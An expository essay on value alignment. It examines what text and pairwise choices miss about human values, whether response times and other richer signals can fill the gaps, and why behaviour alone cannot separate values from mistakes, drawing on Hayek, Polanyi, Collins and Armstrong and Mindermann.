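# Whether Video, Body Signals and Continuous Personal Records Could Capture Values That Text and Choices Miss

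## What text and choices record about values, and what stays tacit

Value alignment research tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people value. This requires some record of those values, and developers now rely mostly on text people have written and choices they have made between options. Some researchers propose adding richer sources, including how long people take to decide, signals from the brain and body, video, physical contact with robots, and continuous recordings of daily life. What these sources could add depends on what text and choices already record and why the rest is missing.

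### Values, preferences and reward functions

A value is something a person considers worth wanting or protecting, and would still consider so after reflection. A preference is a ranking of particular options. For example, Ana has lunch with her elderly mother every Sunday because she values her mother's company and wants her to stay independent. One Sunday, after a week of night shifts, Ana would rather order a takeaway than cook, and would rather cook than cancel. This preference may reflect her values, since she is better company when rested, or it may reflect only tiredness or a wish to use a voucher that expires that night.

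A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A programmer might score Ana's options for Sunday as 3 for the takeaway, 2 for cooking and 0 for cancelling, and an AI system that plans by this rule would look for the action with the highest expected number. The numbers preserve her ranking of the options but not her reasons for it.

If Ana says in a survey that she prefers to cook, that is a stated preference. If she orders a takeaway three Sundays out of four and the delivery company infers that she likes takeaways better, that is a revealed preference, one inferred from her choices. The two conflict, and neither is enough to establish what she values. She may have given the answer that sounded dutiful, and the orders may be lapses that she regrets.

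Revealed preference appeals to people who build AI because behaviour is plentiful and can be studied without asking anyone questions. Its weakness is that behaviour reflects more than values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering mixes values with things such as impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, without distinguishing them. In the paper's example, a person puts career before relationships, and the choices look identical whether ambition or outside pressure drives them. An ordering also has no place for justification. It can record that someone ranks honesty above tact, but it cannot easily record that she does so because honesty lets people trust her.

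### How AI systems learn preferences now

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the result as a document generator that reflects the biases of its training text. That text includes a great deal that people wrote about what matters to them, mixed with their writing about everything else.

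Developers train this generator further to turn it into an assistant, and most rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A dataset may also include numerical ratings, rankings of several replies or written critiques, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says pairs remain common because they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice.

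The usual model of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score, and it turns the gap between two scores into a probability. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives it in this form:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The further the score of item *i* is above the score of item *j*, the more likely a rater is to pick *i*. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. In training, the developers know the raters' verdicts but not the scores, so they adjust the scores to make those verdicts as probable as possible.

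The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and cannot show whether a pair held two good replies or two bad ones. A rater who finds both replies repugnant still has to pick one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy derived from comparisons, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

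Pooling many raters' verdicts hides more. Suppose three raters in four choose reply A over reply B. The fitted gap is about 1.1 whether every rater wavered and leaned slightly towards A, or three-quarters of them would never accept B and the rest would never accept A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". They yield a single score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how the fitting procedure weighs one rater against another.

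Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a single comparison does not show why the rater preferred one reply, or how strongly. Raters have no way to separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public, or to raise a concern that neither reply touches. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant of this type, it asked its raters to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then combined their answers into one reward signal that does not distinguish a deep moral commitment from a taste for short paragraphs.

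Written answers record some of what comparisons leave out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%; most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness: some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, which a choice between two replies cannot express. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind readily rather than what people would say after long thought. They were also hard to interpret. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into values reached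 a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Developers also write values down themselves. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI model judges replies against a short list of written principles. Edelman and colleagues object that a principle written in plain words does not determine how to apply it. In their example, a student asks a system instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. "Helpful" can describe giving the answers, which helps the student pass, refusing, which helps the student learn, or explaining the ideas without the answers, which is somewhere between.

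### An audit of 94 papers

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the field separates values from preferences, based on 94 papers on value alignment. The researchers started from four much-cited papers on training AI with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were central. Two of the researchers then scored each paper against a list of questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology.

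They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Of the papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% used some form of utility maximization (choosing whatever scores highest on a single numerical scale), and 91% did not say whose values they meant. A research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) gives examples of this use of preferences, in which fairness becomes a preference that models avoid offensive stereotypes, and explainability becomes a preference that models explain how they reached a decision.

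The 79% is best read as "a large majority", because the scorers agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Two people who each answered "no" at random 80% of the time would agree on about two-thirds of the papers. The scorers agreed more often on whether values are measurable (89%) and whether preferences stand in for them (86%). The sample ends in 2024 and leans toward human feedback, since papers that cite the founding work on that method are likely to use it. Still, it covers the methods developers came to use to train assistants, and those methods mostly do not distinguish values from preferences. Someone who equates the two will expect more preference data to close any gap. A person needs a separate idea of value to ask what a complete set of preferences would still leave out.

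### Hayek and Polanyi

Doubts that anyone could collect what people want in one place predate AI. The economist Friedrich Hayek raised them against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that no single mind ever holds all the relevant facts, which are scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. These include "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". In his view, if one mind did hold all the facts, including everyone's preferences and every available resource, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic.

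Most of Hayek's examples concern knowledge of means, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, or an estate agent's knowledge of passing opportunities. He wrote that this sort of knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics requires lumping together things that differ in place, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. Some of this knowledge is also unspoken, since people constantly use rules and symbols whose meaning they do not understand, a theme Hayek developed further in later work.

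Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices coordinate them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing why the price rose. A price resembles a reward score, since both compress many circumstances into one number. But a buyer who sees the price of tin still decides using what only the buyer knows, whereas an AI system that acts on a learned reward function makes the decision itself.

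Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that machine learning has weakened Hayek's premise. Firms now digitise paper records and train models on the recorded practice of experts, so much know-how that only people once held can be transferred and accumulated centrally. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but detailed sales data can reverse that advantage. This is a serious economic argument, but it applies less directly to values. Sales data show that the customer keeps buying peppermint, but not whether she would endorse the habit if she thought about it.

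Hayek's problem is that knowledge is scattered among people. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that each of us can also know more than we can tell. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot, or does not, put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist, who keeps her balance by a pattern of small muscular acts that she cannot describe. She relies on those acts while attending to the ride, and if she turned her whole attention to them, her performance would break down. Polanyi found the same structure in a doctor recognising a disease and in anyone reading a mood in a face.

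Two of Polanyi's examples bear on whether recording more would help. Investigators showed Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold. Fuchs hesitated, and recognised the man only when they showed him a film of Gold walking about. His knowledge of Gold had not changed, but the film contained something he could use that the photographs lacked. Polanyi also reports experiments in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a million times. An instrument may therefore sometimes pick up what a person cannot tell. Polanyi accepted that studies of skilled movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, but he held that such studies always remain incomplete.

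Both arguments matter for an ambitious idea in alignment, that an AI should model what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and serve that rather than their passing preferences. The idea answers the complaint that preferences mix values with impulse. But a model of someone's reflection needs a starting point, and Hayek's argument is a reason to expect that much of it lies in circumstances only the person knows. Asking the person would fill in some of this, but Polanyi's argument is a reason to expect gaps to remain, because people cannot list all the cues their judgement relies on. Even with a list, the system could not predict where Ana's reflection would end without her way of judging that one case resembles another, which is itself a skill of the kind Polanyi described. Edelman and colleagues add that somebody has to decide what counts as "full information",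 and that no amount of preference data contains that decision.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

"Tacit" covers several obstacles to recording values, and no single instrument overcomes all of them. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe with some effort but don't, either because they are keeping a secret or because it doesn't occur to them that the other person needs to know. For example, Ana never mentions money at Sunday lunch because her mother is ashamed of an old debt and Ana wants to spare her. She has never been asked about this in a survey, and her choices on a delivery app don't show it. She would explain it if someone she trusts asked her a good question.

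Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. For example, when Ana's mother gets up from the table, Ana holds her arm firmly enough to steady her but not to lift her, because being lifted would humiliate her. Ana can say that she values her mother's independence, but she can't say how much pressure to use, although a sensor on her mother's sleeve could measure it.

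Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. Collins's standard examples are the rules of a language and the sense of how to ride a bicycle in traffic. In Ana's family, a guest must refuse a second helping before accepting it, and a host must press the offer. Every member of the community can judge how often a host can press before hospitality turns into bullying, but none could write out the rule. Ana did not set this standard and cannot change it alone, and it changes as the people around her change. Without this standard, her value of treating a guest well has no definite content.

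In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins argues that people can in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but not collective tacit knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". AI researchers have reason to contest the claim about collective knowledge. Collins also insists that the three kinds usually occur together. In his example, a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because the community sets the standard for a good strike even though the strike itself is a bodily skill. The pressure of Ana's grip is likewise somatic, but she shares the idea behind it, that an old woman should rise by herself if she can, with the people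 she grew up among.

### Three ways of being missing

A value can be absent from a record for different reasons, and the reason governs what would help.

A value may be missing from the record because no question, choice or camera has happened to capture it, as with Ana's silence about the debt.

A person may be unable to articulate a value, in whole or in part. Usually they can name the value easily but have trouble saying how it applies. In half of the PRISM answers, people asked for truthfulness, but the word did not show what would satisfy them. Asking more questions in such cases brings diminishing returns, but behaviour, movement or bodily response may provide information that words do not.

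A value may also not have formed yet. Ana has never had to consider whether her mother should move in with her or go into a care home. If an interviewer presses her, she will give an answer, but it may not reflect any view she held before the question. *AI Agents and Hard Choices (2025)* makes a related point about choices where a person has no preference because no common measure ranks the options. It argues that preference data cannot reveal values in such cases, and that methods relying on this data must assume a preference always exists. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent the absence of a preference. If someone has no view and answers at random, their answers split evenly and the model gives both options equal scores, just as it would for someone who had thought the matter through and judged them equally good.

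These reasons only partly match the distinction that matters most for richer recording, which is between limits of data and limits in principle. Suppose the existing records leave open a question about what a person values at a given moment. The gap is a limit of data if more or different recordings would close it, and a limit in principle if it would remain however much anyone recorded. Neither cost nor decency affects this classification. A gap that only a camera in Ana's bedroom would close is still a limit of data, whether or not anyone should install the camera.

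When text and choices miss a value because nobody recorded it, the limit is one of data, almost by definition. When the value has not yet formed, the limit is one of principle until it does, because there is nothing to record, though a rich record might support a good forecast of what Ana will come to value. The dispute is over values that people have but cannot articulate. A better instrument may detect these if they leave a trace in movement, timing or physiology. But no instrument can distinguish two sets of values that would produce the same recordings, and a theorem about values and mistakes shows that behaviour alone leaves some sets of values indistinguishable in this way. Response times, brain signals, video, touch and lifelogs (continuous or near-continuous records of one person's daily life) can therefore help only with limits of data, and the question is how much of what text and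 choices miss they can recover and how much is a limit in principle.

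## How response times settle what choices alone leave open

Response times are the easiest of the richer sources to collect, since any computer that records a choice can also record how long it took. They are also the clearest example of how one added signal can fill a gap in choice data. Choices do not show how strongly each rater felt, so pooling them can give a false picture of what a group wants on average. Under certain assumptions, response times correct that picture.

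### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if enough data, combined with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose every customer at a shop buys one loaf and one pint of milk, and the shop records only the totals. Nobody can work out the price of a loaf from these records, because many pairs of prices add up to the same total. A million more customers buying the same two items would not help, but one customer buying only a loaf would show what it costs.

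Preferences can be unidentifiable in the same way. If two different sets of preferences would lead people to make the same choices, observing more choices will not tell them apart. If some other kind of recording would tell them apart, the gap is still a limit of data.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have long known that people answer easy questions faster than hard ones. The working-paper version of *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes this pattern in judgements of which of two numbers is larger, choices between colours, and choices between money now and money later. People tend to take longer to choose when the options are closer in value.

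The drift-diffusion model describes this pattern mathematically. A person comparing options *x* and *y* starts with no leaning and accumulates evidence over time. Part of this evidence is random noise, and the rest builds up at a steady rate *v*, called the drift. The drift equals the utility of *x* minus the utility of *y*, where utility is the number that a reward function gives to an option. The person chooses *x* when the running total reaches a threshold *b*, and *y* when it reaches −*b*. A higher threshold represents more caution, since the person waits for more evidence before deciding.

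A strong preference produces a steep drift, which reaches the threshold quickly and seldom ends up at the wrong one. The model gives exact formulas for both effects:

$$P(\text{choose } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}} \qquad\qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and time is in the model's own units. When *v* is zero, the mean time is *b*².

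The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of 2*bv*. Choices therefore depend only on the product of threshold and drift, so a cautious person with a mild preference can pick *x* as often as a hasty person with a strong one. For example, someone with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25 picks *x* 73% of the time, as does someone with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5. But the first takes 3.7 units of time on average, and the second takes 0.92.

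### Two populations that choose alike

A harder problem arises when people differ from one another. Suppose two populations each choose between *x* and *y*, and everyone has a threshold of 1. In the first population, everyone very slightly prefers *x*. In the second, three-quarters moderately prefer *x* and the remaining quarter strongly prefer *y*.

| | Population one | Population two |
|---|---|---|
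| Drift *v* | 0.098 for everyone | +0.5 for three-quarters, −3 for one quarter |
| Share choosing *x* | 55% | 55% |
| Average utility of *x* minus *y* | +0.10 | −0.375 |
| Mean response time | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Mean time of those who choose *y* | 1.00 | 0.60 |

If each person chooses once, anonymously, the choices from the two populations look the same however many people take part. A developer who fits a single Bradley–Terry score to the choices from either population will conclude that *x* is slightly better. For population two, this reverses the average preference, because each choice counts the same however strongly the person feels.

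The response times differ, and in population two the people who choose *y* are the ones who answer fast. Whether the majority's mild preference should give way to the minority's strong aversion is a moral question that response times can't answer. But anyone who wants to ask it has to know that this disagreement exists, and choices alone don't show it.

### Recovering the average from anonymous answers

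Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices with response times identify the average preference in a setting where choices alone do not. They assume that people's drifts vary in any way within some bounds, that everyone shares one threshold, and that each person answers only once and anonymously. The result holds even when nobody knows the threshold in advance.

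Their estimator records each choice of *x* as +1 and each choice of *y* as −1, multiplies it by a weight that is larger for faster answers, and averages the results. With a threshold of 1, the weight is about 3 for an answer after a quarter of a time unit, about 1 after half a unit, about 0.16 after one unit, and close to zero after two. The researchers derived the weights so that a person's weighted answer equals their drift on average, whatever that drift is. A single answer is a very noisy estimate of one person's drift, but the noise cancels out over a large group and leaves the average drift.

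The weights depend on the threshold, which the researchers estimate from the fastest answers. A higher threshold makes very fast answers rarer, and how rare the very fastest ones are depends much more on the threshold than on anyone's drift.

A method that relies on choices alone can select an option much worse than the best one. Echenique and colleagues cite an earlier result in which β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 10, in the worst-case population, the best option has about five times the average utility of the one a choice-only method selects, even with unlimited data. With response times, this ratio falls to 1 as data accumulate, provided the assumptions hold.

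The researchers also tried the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people in an existing experiment, where each choice was between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of between one day and a year. They used each person's choices to estimate how that person weighed money against delay, and took the average of these estimates as their target. Then they pooled the answers without names and tried to recover the target from random samples. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when an estimate has the same ratio of money weight to delay weight as the target. The choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, while the method that also used response times reached about 0.998 with 5,000 answers.

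This supports the theory, though the margin is small because the choice-only method was already close to the target. The target also came from choices, many of them by each named person. So the experiment shows that response times can make up for not knowing who made each choice, but it doesn't show that they measure utility correctly.

An earlier paper, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025), tested what response times add when we know who made each choice. It fitted models separately to each of 100 people from the same experiment, using each person's first 100 choices to predict the remaining 40 or so. The model trained on choices alone got 7.5% of the predictions wrong, and the model that also used response times got 6.3% wrong, a difference of about half a prediction per person. But adding response times raised the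 estimate of patience for almost 90% of people. Models that make nearly the same predictions can therefore give different estimates of a person's preferences.

### What times show without a full model

The drift-diffusion model makes detailed assumptions about how people decide. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that a much weaker assumption is enough to establish which option has the higher average utility. They assume only that people answer faster when the difference in utility is larger, without specifying how much faster.

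Their working paper gives an example of how the majority's choice can mislead. People choose between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-twenty chance of paying 20. Their attitudes to risk vary, and 60% take the sure payment. But those who prefer the ticket do so more strongly, so the ticket has the higher average utility. An analyst who assumed that strengths of preference were symmetrical, as standard models do, would wrongly conclude that the sure payment has the higher average utility.

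Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose a test that keeps a running count of the votes, from the fastest answer to the slowest. If *x* is level or ahead throughout the count, its average utility is at least as high as that of *y*, whatever the distribution of preferences. If the lead changes, the test is inconclusive. In population two above, the very earliest answers would favour *y* by more than four to one, and *x* would overtake only later. The test would therefore not support the 55% majority's choice, but it would not detect that *y* is better on average.

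If we also assume that noise is symmetrical, response times can rank options that nobody has compared directly. If people choose *z* over *x* slowly and *z* over *y* quickly, then *x* is closer to *z* in value than *y* is, and so ranks above *y*. The analyst should compare percentiles of the response times rather than averages, and the right percentile depends on how often *z* won. For example, if *z* beat *x* 75% of the time, the right measure is the time by which a third of the choices of *z* had been made, but if *z* won only 60% of the time, it is the time by which two-thirds had been made.

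### Strong preferences

Response times add most when nearly everyone makes the same choice. With a threshold of 1, a person with a drift of 3 picks the less-liked option about once in 400 choices, and a person with a drift of 6 does so about once in 160,000. It would take a great many choices to tell them apart, but the second person takes half as long to answer on average.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove a general version of this for reward functions that are weighted sums of an option's features. As preferences get stronger, the error grows exponentially with the choice-only method but only polynomially with their method, which also uses response times. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons and a threshold of 2.5, the mean squared error of the learned reward was 20.2 from choices alone and 10.1 with times. Decisions improved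 less, with the total reward lost through wrong picks in new pairs falling from 0.38 to 0.31. The strength of a preference matters less for picking the better of two options than for weighing a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

These results show what response times could contribute if people behaved as the model describes. The researchers generated every response time from the model, including those for an existing dataset of AI-generated images, and gave everyone the same reward function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, come somewhat closer to real behaviour. They fitted the model to participants in three real datasets, then simulated a system that had limited time to find each participant's favourite option. The system made fewer mistakes when it used response times. In separate tests on synthetic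 data, the advantage came mostly from strong preferences, and response times added little when preferences were weak.

### A test on real annotators

The most relevant evidence for training chatbots comes from people comparing written replies, and so far it is discouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Because the method ranks each annotator's times separately, it doesn't matter that some annotators are quicker than others, and because it uses only the order of the times, a few extreme values have little effect.

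On simulated response times, the method matched the standard one with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models and each pair was judged four times. Even after they grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, the real response times were useless for telling how strong a preference was.

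The researchers suggest that the annotation task may explain this result. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge the replies on separate qualities and justify their answers, all of which lengthened the recorded times. A simpler task might give a better result, but the simulations don't show that it would. When the same method used agreement among the four annotators instead of time, accuracy on a separate benchmark improved by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" improved it by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On this dataset, then, having more choices about the same pair was the best guide to how strong a preference was.

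### Where the assumptions fail

The recorded time includes reading as well as deciding. If reading takes everyone the same fixed time, Echenique and colleagues can estimate that time from the answers and subtract it. They leave open the case where reading time varies unpredictably from person to person, though they suggest including the length of a reply as a feature in the model. Li and colleagues found that ignoring this extra time made little difference in their three datasets. Reading time is harder to account for when people compare two long chatbot replies, because reading them can take far longer than choosing between them.

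Attention causes a different problem. The basic model assumes that the drift stays constant, but in an extension described by Echenique and colleagues (2025), it shifts towards whichever option the person is looking at. The effect of a page layout that draws the eye to one reply could then be mistaken for a preference. Crowdworkers may also look away from the task, and someone who stops to answer a message will appear almost indifferent. Li and colleagues suggest using eye tracking to detect such lapses. Response times are free to collect, but eye tracking would make the process more intrusive.

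The assumption of a shared threshold is the most serious one for anyone interested in values, since people may take longer over a question because it matters to them. In the model, a person with a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1 takes 0.92 units of time and picks the preferred option 73% of the time. If she raises her threshold to 2 because the question is grave, she takes about 3 units and picks it 88% of the time. Her preference is just as strong and her answer is more reliable, but a method that assumed a threshold of 1 would give such a slow answer almost no weight.

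Echenique and colleagues show that when people's thresholds differ, their estimate settles on the lowest threshold in the group, so the answers of the most careful people count for too little. The error is small if the thresholds are close together. Where thresholds differ by topic or type of annotator, the researchers propose estimating a separate one for each group. That would help if everyone slows down over moral questions, but not if only some people do.

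The estimator also relies on the shared threshold, and on a further assumption that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, to put different people's utilities in a common unit before adding them. If one person's utilities, noise and threshold were all twice as large as another's, the two would make the same choices in the same times, so no amount of data on choices and response times could show that one of them cared twice as much. Response times therefore identify the average preference only if we assume that people do not differ in this way.

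### Strength without endorsement

When the assumptions hold, response times show how strongly people prefer one option to another, which is often unclear from choices alone. But response times don't show whether people would stand by that preference on reflection. After a week of night shifts, Ana might pick the takeaway within a second. That is good evidence that she much prefers it that evening, but a craving or a habit could produce an equally quick answer.

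Some economists instead read a fast answer as a sign that the person may have given it little thought. In their 2025 paper, Echenique and colleagues mention a line of research, associated with the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that uses response times to separate instinctive choices from reasoned ones. The two readings are compatible, since an instinctive preference can also be strong. But a system that gives more weight to quick answers will also give more weight to impulses, unless it has some other way to recognise them.

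## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even a complete record of behaviour cannot separate a person's values from her mistakes without an added assumption that the record does not supply. A long record might show that Ana orders takeaways only after night shifts and cooks whenever she is rested. The takeaways then begin to look like lapses, but an observer would need such an assumption to conclude that they are. This is the strongest formal argument that part of the gap is a limit in principle.

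### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and tries to find behaviour that earns a high total reward. Researchers describe the person's world as a set of situations, the actions open to her in each, and the odds that an action leads from one situation to another. Her policy is the rule for what she does in every situation.

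To get from a policy back to a reward function, an algorithm needs a model of how the person chooses. A common one assumes that she usually picks the action with the best prospects and sometimes slips at random:

$$P(\text{action } a \text{ in situation } s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\sigma}}$$

Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the immediate reward for action *a* plus the rewards she can expect later, and σ sets how often she makes mistakes. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with *Q* in place of scores.

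The method works well where the assumption is nearly true. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Most drivers want to arrive quickly and safely and are fairly good at doing so, so treating their choices as nearly right introduces little error.

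### An ambiguity that other data can remove

Even when the observer knows how someone plans, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose one reward function gives a driver 10 points for getting home. Another gives the same 10 points, plus 5 for turning onto the bridge road and minus 5 for crossing the bridge. Every trip that includes the turn also includes the crossing, so the extra points cancel and the driver would choose the same routes under either function. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who watches behaviour in a single environment cannot rule out adjustments of this form, however rich the data.

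The shortfall grows if the observer must also infer the driver's beliefs about where each road leads. Rawat and Rust count 211 unknowns in a problem with ten situations and two actions in each, while the driver's policy supplies only ten numbers.

Changing the environment can help resolve this ambiguity. If roadworks divert the road away from the bridge, a driver who gained 5 points from the turn would start making it for its own sake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments determines her reward function up to a constant. The ambiguity therefore comes from limited data, but the proof assumes that the observer knows how she plans.

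### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, and so can predict what she will do in every situation. No camera could reveal that much, and watching her for longer would add nothing.

Their main premise is that behaviour results from a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy π:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

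The planner includes all a person's skill at getting what she wants, along with her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Because people err systematically, not just at random, the observer has to infer the planner as well as the reward function.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy is enough to prove this. Even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI system does on that person's behalf, there is a possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

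### A third drink

The planner in that proof is contrived, but more realistic planners raise the same problem. Suppose Ana takes a third glass of wine at parties but stops at two when she is driving home. The table gives three accounts of her behaviour, each pairing a reward function with a planner. Stopping at two always scores 0.

| | Skilled | Impulsive | Contrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she values | Drinking, except before driving | Sobriety | The reverse of the skilled account |
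| Score for a third glass, not driving | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score for a third glass, driving | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| How she plans | Picks the higher score | Adds 2 to the score of the glass in front of her, then picks the higher | Picks the lower score |
| What she does | Drinks unless driving | Drinks unless driving | Drinks unless driving |

The impulsive account assumes that seeing a glass makes drinking seem 2 points better to Ana than it really is for her. At a party, this raises its value from −1 to +1, so she drinks. When she has to drive, it raises the value only from −5 to −3, so she doesn't. The contrary account explains the same behaviour by assuming that she wants to be sober at parties and drunk at the wheel, but always does the opposite of what she wants.

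A video of every drink Ana ever takes could not show which of the three accounts is correct, because all three predict everything in it. But an AI assistant that accepted the skilled account would order the wine, one that accepted the impulsive account would help her stop, and one that accepted the contrary account would offer her a drink before she drove.

Observing more of Ana's behaviour would not settle the matter. Suppose she pours the rest of the bottle away the next morning and says she wishes she had stopped. Most people would take this as a sign that the impulsive account is right. But speaking and pouring are behaviour too, and a defender of the skilled account could add that in the mornings Ana values an empty bottle and sympathy. This explanation fits all the footage, and we find it strained because we already have ideas about what people are like.

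### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and show that the simplest pairs include absurd ones. In one, the person values nothing, and her planner follows her policy. In another, she gets one point for whatever she does and none for anything else, so she never makes a mistake. Either pair takes only a few more lines than a program for the policy. No pair can be much shorter than that program, because running a pair's planner on its reward function generates the policy.

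Goals can make behaviour easier to describe. If we know that Ana wants to see her mother on Sundays, we can predict which bus she will take if either of them moves house, which we can't do from a list of her past journeys. The shortest program for Ana's policy may well contain something like this goal, but we could still count the goal as part of her planner and leave her reward function empty.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each case. The case against using simplicity to choose between accounts does not depend on this conjecture. If we reverse the reward function in any pair of planner and reward function, and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it is given, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and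 the program is barely longer. The contrary account of Ana's drinking is the skilled account with both reversals. So even if simplicity ruled out an empty reward function, we could not use it to tell whether Ana values something or its opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language that can express operations such as reversal briefly, as ordinary languages can. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

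The observer therefore needs a belief, not derived from observation, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper calls this a normative assumption and compares the problem to David Hume's argument that descriptions of how things are cannot by themselves establish how things ought to be.

### Evidence from inside the decision

A policy specifies what Ana does in each situation but not how she decides to do it. The theorem therefore covers only behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann discuss evidence from inside the decision process separately. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls, so whoever has the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him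 win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but evidence of how she decided would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

This only works if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. *Learning human preferences*, an online essay, distinguishes black-box knowledge, which covers only what an agent does, from white-box knowledge, which covers what goes on inside it. Even with white-box knowledge, someone has to decide which parts to call preferences and which to call beliefs or errors.

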